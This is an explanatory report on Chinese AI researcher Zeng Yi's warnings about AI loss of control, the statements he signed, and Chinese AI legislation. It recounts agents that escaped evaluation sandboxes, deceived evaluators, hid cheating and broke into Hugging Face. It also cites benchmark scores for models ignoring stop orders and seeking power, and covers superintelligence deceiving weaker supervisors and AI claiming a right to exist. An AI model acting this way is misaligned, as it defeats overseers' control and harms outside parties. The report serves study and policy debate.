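# Zeng Yi on AI loss of control and Chinese AI governance

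## Who Zeng Yi is and which warnings he has signed

Zeng Yi (曾毅) is a Chinese artificial intelligence researcher who works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics and governance. He spent most of his career at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), China's national research academy. He has sat on a state committee for AI governance, has advised several United Nations bodies, and is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Since 2023 he has publicly warned that AI could escape human control and cause human extinction, and he has signed international statements on that danger. He addresses most of this to AI developers, the UN and the world in general, and much less of it to the Chinese government, so it is harder to tell what he wants from China in particular.

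### Research and posts

Brain-inspired AI borrows structures and mechanisms from human and animal brains so that machines might do more than find patterns in data. Zeng was already deputy director of the academy's Research Center for Brain-inspired Intelligence when the Berggruen Institute, a think tank with a strong interest in philosophy, chose him as a fellow for 2018–2019, according to Warp, Weft, and Way's *Berggruen Institute Announces 2018-2019 Class of Fellows in U.S. and China*. His research group's page, BrainCog's *Yi Zeng*, lists him as director of the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab and founding director of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, both at the Institute of Automation. He also held professorships at the academy's university, in its schools of future technology and humanities.

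Zeng's slides for a talk, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, include his work on robots that recognise themselves and on theory of mind, the ability to grasp what someone else believes or wants. His laboratory is trying to build these abilities because he thinks current AI lacks them. He told the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao in 2023 that large language models have no concept of "I", so they cannot tell themselves from others, take another's point of view or understand an emotion.

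His policy work goes back at least to 25 May 2019, when a team he led published the Beijing AI Principles, according to *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. The principles covered the long-term research, governance and planning of AI, four years before Zeng's warnings about extinction drew attention abroad. By April 2025, he was a board member of China's National Governance Committee for Next Generation Artificial Intelligence, according to SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a speaker profile from a Singapore government website. The same profile lists him as an expert on the UN's advisory body on AI, which he had joined in October 2023, on UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics and on a World Health Organization group on AI in healthcare. Paris Peace Forum's *Zeng Yi* adds that he founded two networks, one on AI for sustainable development and one on military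 AI and arms control. It also mentions his briefing to the UN Security Council, which he gave in July 2023. These expert and advisory roles let him present his views to policymakers but don't give him the power to license or halt an AI system.

If published descriptions of him were up to date, Zeng moved from the Institute of Automation to Renmin University of China between February and July 2026. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), which carried excerpts from a People's Daily interview on 12 February, described him as a researcher at the institute. In April he spoke in Washington on a panel chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. Tsinghua I-AIIG, the Tsinghua University institute whose dean was on the same panel, gave only his Beijing-AISI title. On 4 July the news site Guancha (观察者网), in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), called him Wu Yuzhang Chair Professor at Renmin's Gaoling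 School of Artificial Intelligence and still dean of Beijing-AISI. The 2023 and 2024 statements all date from his years at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### Five terms

Loss of control (失控) here means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no established definition of the term in the Chinese literature. Chinese writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so they count any situation that falls short of their own definition of control as a loss of it.

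The difficulty then lies in what "control" means. If it means a working off switch, only a machine that resists shutdown counts as a loss of control. But operators never had control of large language models if it means being able to predict and explain what a system does. Two Chinese documents can therefore both warn of 失控 and refer to quite different dangers.

Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. It overlaps with loss of control, but either can occur without the other. A trading program could run out of control and ruin only a bank, and people could do irreparable harm with AI weapons that remained under their control.

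Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that approaches or reaches human ability across a wide range of tasks. In the China Daily excerpts, Zeng describes it as still an information-processing tool. Superintelligence surpasses human intelligence in every respect, and Zeng, unlike many other writers, also regards it as life-like, with a consciousness of its own. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit behind two of the statements below, has a less demanding definition. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which an unconscious machine could do.

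Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human intentions and values. It differs from control in that an aligned system would do what people want even if nobody could stop it.

### The pause letter of March 2023

The first statement came in the month that OpenAI released GPT-4. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The letter's longer-term demands included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm. It collected 31,810 signatures.

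Zeng's signature was among the early ones. In *对话曾毅* ("A conversation with Zeng Yi"), a May 2023 interview for Wen Hui Bao, Shen (沈, 2023) asked him why he had signed. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also lists his signature. MIRI is an American group that has long warned of extinction from AI.

Several less prominent people in mainland China and Hong Kong signed too. Communications Today's *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, includes interviews with some of them. Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University thought only a couple of years remained before AI outgrew human expectations. Alfonso Ngan of the University of Hong Kong was concerned with students and coursework. Zhang Yizhe of Nanjing University of Science and Technology signed to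 support the letter's points on security, but said he did not agree with everything in it.

Zhang's remark is a fair guide to what signing a long letter means. A signer endorses the central request, a temporary halt to training models above a certain level of capability, but not necessarily every premise. The letter states that this "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". Signing committed a person to act only if he ran a laboratory that was training such a model. The Future of Life Institute checks signatures by email and marks some as verified after direct contact or a public declaration. This process establishes who signed, but not how much of the text they accept.

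Zeng's reasons for signing were narrower than the letter's rhetoric. The letter described "ever more powerful digital minds" that might one day replace humanity, while Zeng told Shen that existing AI is a tool that only looks intelligent, with no real understanding. He was worried about haste. He said generative AI was developing so fast that a potential risk could become an actual one within weeks, and that companies were rushing into large models while few of them talked about prevention. He thought a six-month pause was worth trying and better than no preparation, but not long enough to think the risks through and guard against them.

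He also knew that many other Chinese people disagreed. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023), which Zeng wrote with three colleagues, reports an anonymous online survey of 566 people across China, completed by 4 April.

| Position on a six-month pause | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% |
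| Pause research on all large models | 5.65% |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% |

Respondents were hardly divided on whether every large model used in social services should have a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework. About 91 per cent wanted one, as did 81 per cent of those who worked on large models. The survey was a quick online questionnaire and most respondents already used such models, so it does not represent Chinese opinion as a whole. It does suggest that people in Zeng's professional circles were much more willing to support mandatory safety rules than a halt.

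No halt followed. The Decoder, an AI news site, judged that the letter stirred debate but did not affect the industry's pace.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another American non-profit, kept its warning to a single sentence. Its *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted experts to be able to voice concern about the most severe risks and to see how many others shared it. Zeng signed as director of the brain-inspired AI laboratory at CAS.

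More than 370 people had signed at the launch, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk, backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). The other two Chinese researchers were Ya-Qin Zhang (Zhang Yaqin), a former president of the technology company Baidu, and Xianyuan Zhan, both of Tsinghua University. The center's later, longer list includes Cai Hengjin again and Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. It also includes employees of two Chinese AI developers, Hongwei Qin of SenseTime and Hongyi Zhang of ByteDance.

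This sentence commits signers to more about extinction than the pause letter did, but to almost nothing on policy. Signers accept that extinction from AI is a real enough possibility to deserve priority worldwide. The sentence gives no probability or date, doesn't explain how extinction would come about, and proposes no measure against it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it and kept building frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

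Zeng filled in some of the gaps within days in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, a June 2023 essay published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance and also by the Chinese newspaper Global Times. He wrote that the pause letter and the CAIS statement were meant to find a path to AI's "steady and healthy development", not to impede it. He wanted the CAIS statement to reach developers first, because he thought they had a duty to ensure that AI poses no existential risk, and then users, governments, the media and the public. He conceded that only a minority had signed so far, but argued that a minority that steps forward early can bring the majority along.

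This reading is softer than the pause letter's text supports. A moratorium by government order would certainly impede some development, if only for six months. Zeng's phrasing makes the two statements easier to reconcile with a national policy in favour of AI, and he may have chosen it for that reason, though he also opened the essay by calling AI a driving force for the advancement of society. He made no request of Beijing beyond what he asked of every other government.

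### More specific commitments, 2023–2024

Zeng also signed three statements from a smaller forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together. They show more of what he is prepared to support than the one-sentence CAIS statement does. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him as a signatory at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024 and in Venice in September 2024.

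The Oxford signatories called in general terms for coordinated research and governance. The Beijing signatories proposed red lines prohibiting AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The Venice signatories called for international emergency agreements, safety guarantees for advanced systems, and research into ways to verify developers' and states' safety claims.

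Well-connected Chinese figures signed alongside Zeng. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Ya-Qin Zhang signed all three. The Beijing signatories also included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu; and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The participants presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the organisers say the officials responded enthusiastically.

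### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is much shorter than its earlier text and makes a stronger demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and strong public buy-in. The statement had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Later counts differ. The statement's own site showed 71,390 in July 2026, while the institute's main website has shown 134,015.

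Signers did not all describe the statement the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, called it only a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense". The text still calls for a "prohibition", and signers accept one with no fixed end. Signing does not commit them to a view about who should enforce the prohibition, how to measure consensus or buy-in, or whether work on AI short of superintelligence should slow down.

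Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the 2025 open letter, but it does not name Zeng alongside them. Whether Zeng signed is less clear than it is for the earlier statements. A July 2026 MIRI memo meant to collect this kind of evidence lists him as a signatory of the two 2023 statements but not of this letter. The letter prompted his People's Daily interview, but in the China Daily excerpts neither the editors nor Zeng say that he signed it. He may have done so, but it is safer to count him as a confirmed signatory of the 2023 statements and a sympathetic commentator on the 2025 letter.

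Zeng's sympathy also had limits, since in those excerpts he did not call for a prohibition in his own words. He said that safety must come first, and that it is better to slow down a little to lay "a solid foundation for safety" than to chase quick success and risk something irreversible. He said countries with advanced AI have the greater duty to prevent reckless development. That must include China, although he did not single it out, and he went on to recommend China's Global AI Governance Initiative to the rest of the world.

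## Why he thinks AI could escape control and end humanity

Zeng explained his reasons to the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023, at its first debate on AI. He introduced the briefing as his "personal view", and China's ambassador spoke for the government later in the meeting. Much of the briefing was about good uses of AI, such as protecting biodiversity and spotting disinformation, and about keeping weapons under human control. Only a few sentences were about extinction, and there are two versions of them.

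Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that near-term and long-term AI both "carry a risk of causing human extinction", according to the provisional verbatim record (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023). His own published text, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), refers to "the risk of AI replacing and causing the extinction of humankind", and its reasoning also differs. In the UN record, the risk in both periods comes from the failure to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses, and superintelligence is a further reason in the long term. In Zeng's own text, the short-term risk comes from human weakness and the long-term risk from superintelligence. His own version is the clearer argument, and he seems attached to its wording. Guancha quoted him using almost the same words, including "replacing", at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026.

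### The near-term argument

1. Today's AI processes information without understanding it, so it does not know what life and death are.

Zeng explained why this is dangerous in his June 2023 essay for the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. A system without understanding makes mistakes that people cannot predict. If one of its operations threatened human survival, it would not recognise the threat, and people might notice too late. This could happen long before superintelligence, so he called the short-term danger the more pressing one. He still held this view in late April 2026, when he said at Senator Sanders's panel that companies want people to believe AI really understands, and that this mistaken belief could itself bring catastrophe. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has the transcript.

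The argument works just as well without the premise. A system that understood death perfectly could still cause it, as human murderers do, and a thermostat, which understands nothing, is harmless because it has so little power. The argument depends only on a system being able to do great harm in ways people fail to foresee or stop. The Chinese science writer Fang Shimin (2026), in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How dangerous is AI, really?"), starts from nearly the same premise and reaches a different conclusion. He says that current AI is not truly intelligent and dismisses extinction by superintelligence as science fiction. He accepts that AI out of control could cause a major disaster, and thinks this is increasingly likely now that AI can write code, including its own.

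The premise has also become harder to defend. AI can now write difficult programs and disprove mathematical conjectures, as Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) notes in describing an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki regards current AI as a new kind of mind, formed quite differently from the human brain. These systems have some understanding if understanding means using ideas correctly on problems nobody has solved before.

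Zeng uses "understanding" in a different sense. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) follow Descartes in holding that understanding requires thinking and thinking requires a self, which they say current AI lacks. A machine could not refute this by proving a theorem. But the danger came from what a system can do and how unpredictable it is, and we can infer little about either from a lack of understanding in this sense.

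The agent incidents of 2026 gave Zeng a better case. Agents are AI systems that act on their own to pursue a goal. During OpenAI cybersecurity training in July, agents broke out of their isolated environments, deceived evaluators, tried to hide their cheating and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Zeng told CCTV News (2026), in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* ("As AI oversteps, how can countries hold the line together?"), that the agents had not meant to hurt anyone and were trying everything to solve a problem, but that their methods were unacceptable. This is very close to the danger he described in 2023, though nobody died.

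It also counts against Zeng's claim to Wen Hui Bao that year that language models could not take another's point of view, since deceiving an evaluator seems to require some working model of what the evaluator believes. Zeng and his colleagues also cite research in which language models recognized false beliefs in other agents and induced them.

2. AI can exploit human weaknesses badly enough to threaten everyone.

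The June 2023 essay suggests several ways AI could endanger humanity. AI could inflame hostility, prejudice and misunderstanding between people, autonomous weapons could turn against humans, and computer networks could spread the damage worldwide. Malicious users could make any of this worse.

These could kill a great many people, but the essay does not explain how they would kill everyone. In his briefing, Zeng told the Security Council that AI should not conduct negotiations between countries, because it could amplify deception and distrust, and that humans must keep the final decision on nuclear weapons. He may therefore have in mind a war that AI helps to start. Even so, this evidence supports "catastrophe" better than "extinction."

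### AI as a mirror of human faults

Zeng thinks AI learns from people how to exploit people. On CCTV he said that humans sometimes use immoral means to solve a problem, that the internet is full of examples, and that AI has learned from them. At the Sanders panel he called AI "a mirror" and cited his institute's research, which had found 94 classes of AI safety threat, each with a counterpart in human society. He predicted that AI would be able to use all of humanity's bad behaviour.

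The research is *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from Beijing-AISI. Zeng is a corresponding author on the paper. The 94 risk categories include privacy, hate speech, dangerous science, robots and human extinction. The team adapted existing tests for some categories. For others, they wrote sample cases, used a strong AI model to generate variations, and checked the results by hand. They put the questions to 22 models, and in most categories another model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was unsafe. The score is the percentage of unsafe answers. For behaviour that a model might conceal, such as deliberately doing badly on a test, the team compared the model's answers in a neutral setting with its answers under pressure or temptation.

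Seventeen of 18 models gave unsafe answers less than 5 per cent of the time when asked directly about familiar dangers such as hate speech and illegal activity. Results on the dangers closest to loss of control were much worse and varied widely.

| Model | Ignoring an order to stop | Loss of control and power-seeking | Loss of human agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100% | 10% | 84% |
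| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 17% | 93% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 13% | 10% |

The model received the order to stop during a long task that it had strong incentives to finish. The other two columns come from written scenarios in which the model only had to answer a question. Loss of human agency here means encouraging people to depend on AI until their own judgement deteriorates.

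GPT-5.2 failed every interruption test but none of the power-seeking tests, so the scores do not measure a single tendency to escape control. The scores also give little support to the team's statement that risks such as power-seeking grow "non-linearly" as models gain autonomy. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave unsafe answers in 97 per cent of the power-seeking scenarios, but the newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so in only 10 per cent.

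The scores also don't test the mirror claim, because the benchmark measures how often models misbehave, not where they learned to. Researchers based their sample cases on laws, industry standards, game theory and social psychology, so a match with human faults is to be expected. A proper test would remove examples of a fault from a model's training data and see whether the fault still appeared. It might well appear, because a program that learns by trial and error can discover how to cheat a badly designed scoring rule without any human example. Zeng's claim is a plausible guess about where much bad behaviour comes from, but he presented it as a finding.

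### The long-term argument

3. Nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people, and finding one may take decades.

Zeng developed this point in the interview People's Daily published on 9 January 2026. In the China Daily excerpts, he says that a superintelligence might turn out "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent", and that nobody knows which. Even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could become catastrophic once such a capable system acted on those goals. In his slides, Zeng adds that an AI able to evolve might change its goals, or deceive and destroy people before they knew what was happening.

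But having no reason to protect people doesn't give an AI a reason to kill them, so Zeng's argument also needs something that would bring the two into conflict. The 2023 essay mentions competition for resources, though only as something that "many believe". Writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued more fully that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a superintelligence could push people aside without any ill will.

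4. A superintelligence may see people as people see ants.

The ant analogy shows that one creature can destroy another without hating it, as when a builder levels an ants' nest, but not that extinction is likely. People have not wiped out ants despite being far more intelligent. Ants also had no part in designing people. Zeng and colleagues raise the same objection to Bostrom's similar comparison with gorillas. They argue that gorillas have no effective way to shape human behaviour, while people still have a chance to shape a superintelligence.

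Zeng uses the ants mainly as a moral lesson. At the Sanders panel he defended an earlier remark that people who treat other living things without kindness can hardly expect kindness from a superintelligence. He hopes people will learn more empathy for animals and so teach AI to be altruistic. This works only if a superintelligence follows the human example, but he and his colleagues see no reason why it would keep to conventional human values, so it could ignore that example too.

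### How people would lose control

5. People lose control when they hand decisions to AI, or when they can no longer tell whether, when and how to intervene.

Sanders asked Zeng how AI could become independent of human control. Zeng said that with earlier systems, a person decided whether and how to use the output. He said AI now works so fast that people may miss a danger as it arises, and its behaviour is harder to interpret.

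The Hugging Face break-in shows how the two conditions combine. OpenAI had set a goal and let the agents choose how to reach it, so humans were no longer making the whole decision. According to CCTV, no human ordered any of the steps that followed. The agents then deceived the evaluators and tried to cover up what they had done. Hugging Face did not know at first who was attacking it. Fang writes that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so OpenAI could not have stopped it before then.

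Either condition alone would have been less serious. The agents could have planned the break-in but not carried it out if a person had to approve every outside connection, and staff could have shut the exercise down if an alarm had sounded at the first breach. People could have regained control, and Zeng did not claim otherwise. He said good barriers and outside supervision would have prevented the great majority of such cases.

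Delegating a task is dangerous when nobody can supervise or reverse what is done. A pilot who hands the flying to an autopilot has not lost control, because the pilot can take it back. But supervising AI is getting harder. Guancha reports that the reasoning of new models is now entangled with outside tools, conversations with different people and the work of thousands of other agents.

The account also leaves out agents that exceed their authority. In July 2026 Zeng said that the moment for loss of control arrives when people want to give up their responsibility, which makes it sound like a human choice. But OpenAI had restricted its agents, and they got around the restrictions. By September Zeng was warning about this too, telling CCTV that agents can exceed the range of decisions people have granted them. This problem is harder because refusing to delegate does not protect people from a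 system that exceeds the authority it was given.

### What Gödel and Turing rule out

6. Nobody can prove that an AI system is completely safe.

Zeng's argument begins with David Hilbert, a German mathematician who in the 1920s hoped to put all of mathematics on a single set of formal rules. He wanted the rules to be consistent, so that nobody could derive a contradiction from them; complete, so that every mathematical statement could be proved or disproved; and decidable, so that a mechanical procedure could work out which statements followed from them.

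Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules that a machine could list, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, can neither prove nor disprove some statements. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Zeng concluded at the Sanders panel that provably 100 per cent safe AI "may not apply". By July he was more definite. Guancha quoted him as saying that people can never build a mathematically safe AI, and so should never use AI to make their decisions.

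Turing's result does bear on safety, because it implies that no checker can examine any program and always determine correctly whether it would ever do some forbidden thing, such as launch a missile. If such a checker existed, one could take any program Q with its input and write a new program that runs Q in a sealed simulation and launches the missile if and only if Q stops. The checker's answer for the new program would then reveal whether Q stops, and Turing proved that nothing can determine this for every Q.

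This rules out a general method that works for all programs, but some particular programs can still be proved safe. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program that prints a zero and stops will never launch a missile. Engineers also prove useful facts about real software, such as that a program never reads memory it should not. They can use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", as long as they run only the programs it passes. Under Gödel's theorem, some statements can't be proved within a given set of rules, but "this AI is safe" isn't necessarily one of them.

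In practice, to prove that an AI is safe, someone would have to define harm mathematically, describe the world in which the AI acts, and then reason about billions of numbers that the system learned in training. The proof would cover only the harms and situations in that description. These difficulties support Zeng's conclusion in April that people should maximise safety rather than expect perfection. But they do not support a rule against ever letting AI decide, since people rely on aircraft software, and on one another, without a proof of perfect safety.

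### Super co-alignment and the symbiotic society

Zeng proposes building AI that cares about people. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Zeng and colleagues expect this to fail for superintelligence because people cannot reliably rate work they do not understand. Weaker AI might help with the supervision. In one experiment they cite, a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, and GPT-4 still showed much of its full ability. But a stronger model may deceive a weaker supervisor, and a superintelligence may see no reason to keep learning from one.

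They also think feedback teaches the wrong thing. They borrow from the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming to argue that AI contains neither good nor evil before training, and that human data puts both into it. Feedback is supposed to teach AI to tell the two apart, but they think a system without understanding cannot really know either.

"Super co-alignment" combines external and intrinsic alignment. External alignment uses automated tests and inspection of a model's inner workings to find and correct values that differ from human ones, with people making the final decision. Intrinsic alignment is meant to develop morality in stages. An AI would first acquire a sense of its own body, its experiences and the effects of its actions. It would then learn to tell itself from others, infer what they think and share their feelings. Moral intuition, moral reasoning and altruism would follow.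 This sequence is based on the evolution of morality in mammals, where care for offspring gradually extended to mates, relatives and the group. Developers would have to start while AI is still weak enough to control, much as parents teach a child.

The evidence is preliminary. Besides its self-recognising robots, Zeng's group has built a simple robot model of pain and agents that put others first in some dilemmas. No one has tried anything of this kind on a superintelligence, and the 2025 paper sets out a framework rather than an experiment. It also concedes that understanding what others think can help an AI deceive them. The comparison with mammals is also less reassuring than it looks, because people have all these capacities and still favour their own group and fight wars.

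The last stage is the symbiotic society, in which humans and advanced AI design shared values together. Zeng and colleagues expect AGI and superintelligence to ask for privacy, dignity and the right to exist. This is hard to reconcile with his demand that humans keep control of every decision. If an AI has a right to exist and a say over the rules, humans cannot be the only ones deciding whether to switch it off.

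The 2025 paper limits co-design to AI that has reached AGI or superintelligence, so the two positions can apply to different periods, with people deciding everything now and sharing decisions with AI later. But the paper does not say who would declare that the later period had begun. It also treats AGI as a partner with rights, whereas Zeng described AGI as an information-processing tool in the 2026 interview.

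His remedy is easier to reconcile with his wish that nobody build superintelligence yet. At the Sanders panel he described the October 2025 statement as one that he and two fellow panellists had put forward, so he probably signed it. He said there was still no scientific evidence or practical way to keep superintelligence "safe enough". He also said he did not oppose powerful AI, only its current design. A delay would give researchers time to work on a better design.

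His laboratory's approach to safety depends on machines with a self, but by his own definition a self is part of what makes superintelligence frightening. Before letting such a machine grow powerful, people would need external tests to know that its empathy was real. He and his colleagues warn that a superintelligence might also pass those tests by deception.

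## Loss of control in Chinese law and policy

At Senator Sanders's panel in April 2026, Zeng praised the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, which several Chinese ministries had just issued. The measures cover chatbots and virtual companions that imitate people, and have little to do with extinction. Zeng said companies must not offer children very close, human-like interactions or show them pornography. In Pekingnology's transcript, he calls the measures "very important" and a "vertical law", meaning a law for one sector. They are consistent with what he told the UN Security Council in 2023, that AI should never pretend to be human.

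Speaking about AI and nuclear weapons at the panel, Zeng said that consensus on the dangers was no longer enough and that the world needed "concrete, implementable" action. He did not ask for a general Chinese AI law or a Chinese rule on loss of control, and he gave no task to any Chinese ministry.

### Separate rules and a promised law

Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean on the same panel, described Chinese AI regulation as layered. A committee that included him and Zeng first wrote general governance principles. Laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information provide the legal foundation. Ministries then add rules for particular technologies, and companies sign voluntary safety commitments. Xue said the government tries to act quickly, fill gaps in the rules later and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public.

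Zhang Linghan's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) traces China's rules for particular technologies. Zhang is a law professor in Beijing and a member of the same UN advisory body as Zeng. Regulators began with recommendation algorithms in 2022 and turned to synthetic images, audio and video later that year. Rules on generative AI followed in 2023, on labelling AI-made content in 2025 and on human-like services in 2026. Each set of rules responded to a problem that was already visible. Companies' duties include assessing security, labelling synthetic content and filing details of their algorithms with the regulator. Yao Xu, a governance researcher at Fudan University, told Southern People Weekly that nearly 800 models had completed filing under the generative AI measures by May 2026 (*Yao Xu*, 2026).

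The generative AI measures apply mainly to services and the content they produce. Zhang says they leave room for development at the model level. This approach is sensible for false information, which does no harm until somebody sees it, but poorly suited to loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an evaluation environment, and rules on public services barely cover the evaluation stage.

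A general law could close that gap, and Beijing has been promising one since 2023. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) dates the State Council's plan to draft it to a few months after ChatGPT appeared. In 2026 officials repeatedly promised to speed up:

- At the annual legislative meetings in March, the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would accelerate research on AI legislation.
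- On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said it would speed up the AI Law, as IT Home (IT之家) reported.
- On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the commission, promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, and on safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

China still had no unified national AI law the next day, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation"). On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws, adopted new laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica but none on AI, as People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) shows. At the same session it ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The committee usually meets every two months,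 so China almost certainly entered December without a general AI law.

Some local legislatures have begun legislating on AI. *AI立法地方探路* ("Local AI legislation scouts the way"), a 2026 article in the state magazine Outlook, treats their work as preparation for more forward-looking safety rules.

### Two drafts by scholars

Legal scholars have written several drafts of the AI law that China lacks. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced a Model Law in August 2023, which is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Seven experts, including Zhang Linghan, circulated another draft in March 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Neither draft is a government bill, and both have special provisions for foundation models, the large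 general-purpose models that other products run on.

| Question | 2023 Model Law | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Must humans keep control? | They must be able to supervise and control AI continuously (Art. 4) | Developers and providers must set up human supervision and audits (Art. 9) |
| Which AI faces stricter rules? | Products and services on a "negative list" (Art. 23); foundation models (Art. 43) | "Critical AI", including foundation models above a certain size and scale of use (Art. 50); general AI (Art. 77) |
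| Is permission needed? | Yes, before research, development or release of anything on the list (Art. 24) | Only where another law or regulation requires a licence (Art. 49) |
| Who checks? | Developers of listed AI evaluate safety during development (Art. 42); a mainly external body supervises foundation model development (Art. 43) | Developers and providers of critical AI assess risks at least yearly (Art. 54); the state inspects and tests at random (Art. 62) |
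| Can people stop it? | Providers of listed AI must ensure that humans can intervene or take over at any time (Art. 50) | Developers and providers of critical AI need an emergency plan and may interrupt operation (Art. 56) |

The Model Law is the stricter of the two drafts because companies would need its permits before development. To get one, a company would need "safe and controllable" technical measures and an emergency response plan (Art. 25). If frontier models were on the list, the regulator could refuse to let a laboratory train one. This is the closest either draft comes to the 2023 pause letter.

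It is doubtful, though, whether they would be on the list. Under Article 23, the regulator would consider how important an AI system is and how much harm could follow if it were "attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired". Those are all things that people do to an AI, so the test fits poorly with a system that its own developers can't stop. The duty to let humans take over also applies to companies that provide AI to others, so a laboratory that had not yet released its model might not be bound by it.

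The 2024 draft addresses alignment more directly. Under Article 77, developers of general AI must ensure safety "through value alignment and other technical means", assess it regularly and report the results. The draft defines general AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can use in many fields (Art. 94). This definition is much looser than that of AGI as AI with near-human ability, and today's chatbots could meet it.

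Article 95 undoes much of this by exempting scientific research and free, open-source AI from the whole law. A laboratory could describe a risky training run as research. Many leading Chinese developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and they could argue that the law did not apply to those models. Neither draft bans superintelligence. Fines under both go up to 50 million yuan or a small percentage of annual revenue, which would mean little after a catastrophe.

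### Whether to legislate on frontier risks now

The argument for acting early is that some harm cannot be undone. Chinese regulators wrote their rules on recommendation algorithms after seeing what the algorithms did, and they can still amend them. But amending a law could not reverse human extinction or an AI's permanent escape from control. Zeng reasons the same way when he says it is better to slow down a little than to risk something irreversible. Legislation is also slow. The State Council announced its plan for an AI law in 2023 and China still has none, so if legislators wait for a dangerous system to appear before they start, the law will come several generations of AI too late.

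Taken alone, this argument is too broad, since it could be used to ban any technology about which somebody can imagine a disaster. Its supporters also need evidence that the harm is plausible and a rule that would make it less likely. The agent incidents of 2026 provide some of the evidence, but the rule is harder to write. A law requiring developers to prove that a superintelligence was controllable would amount to a ban, because nobody could meet the requirement, while one requiring only "necessary measures" would change very little.

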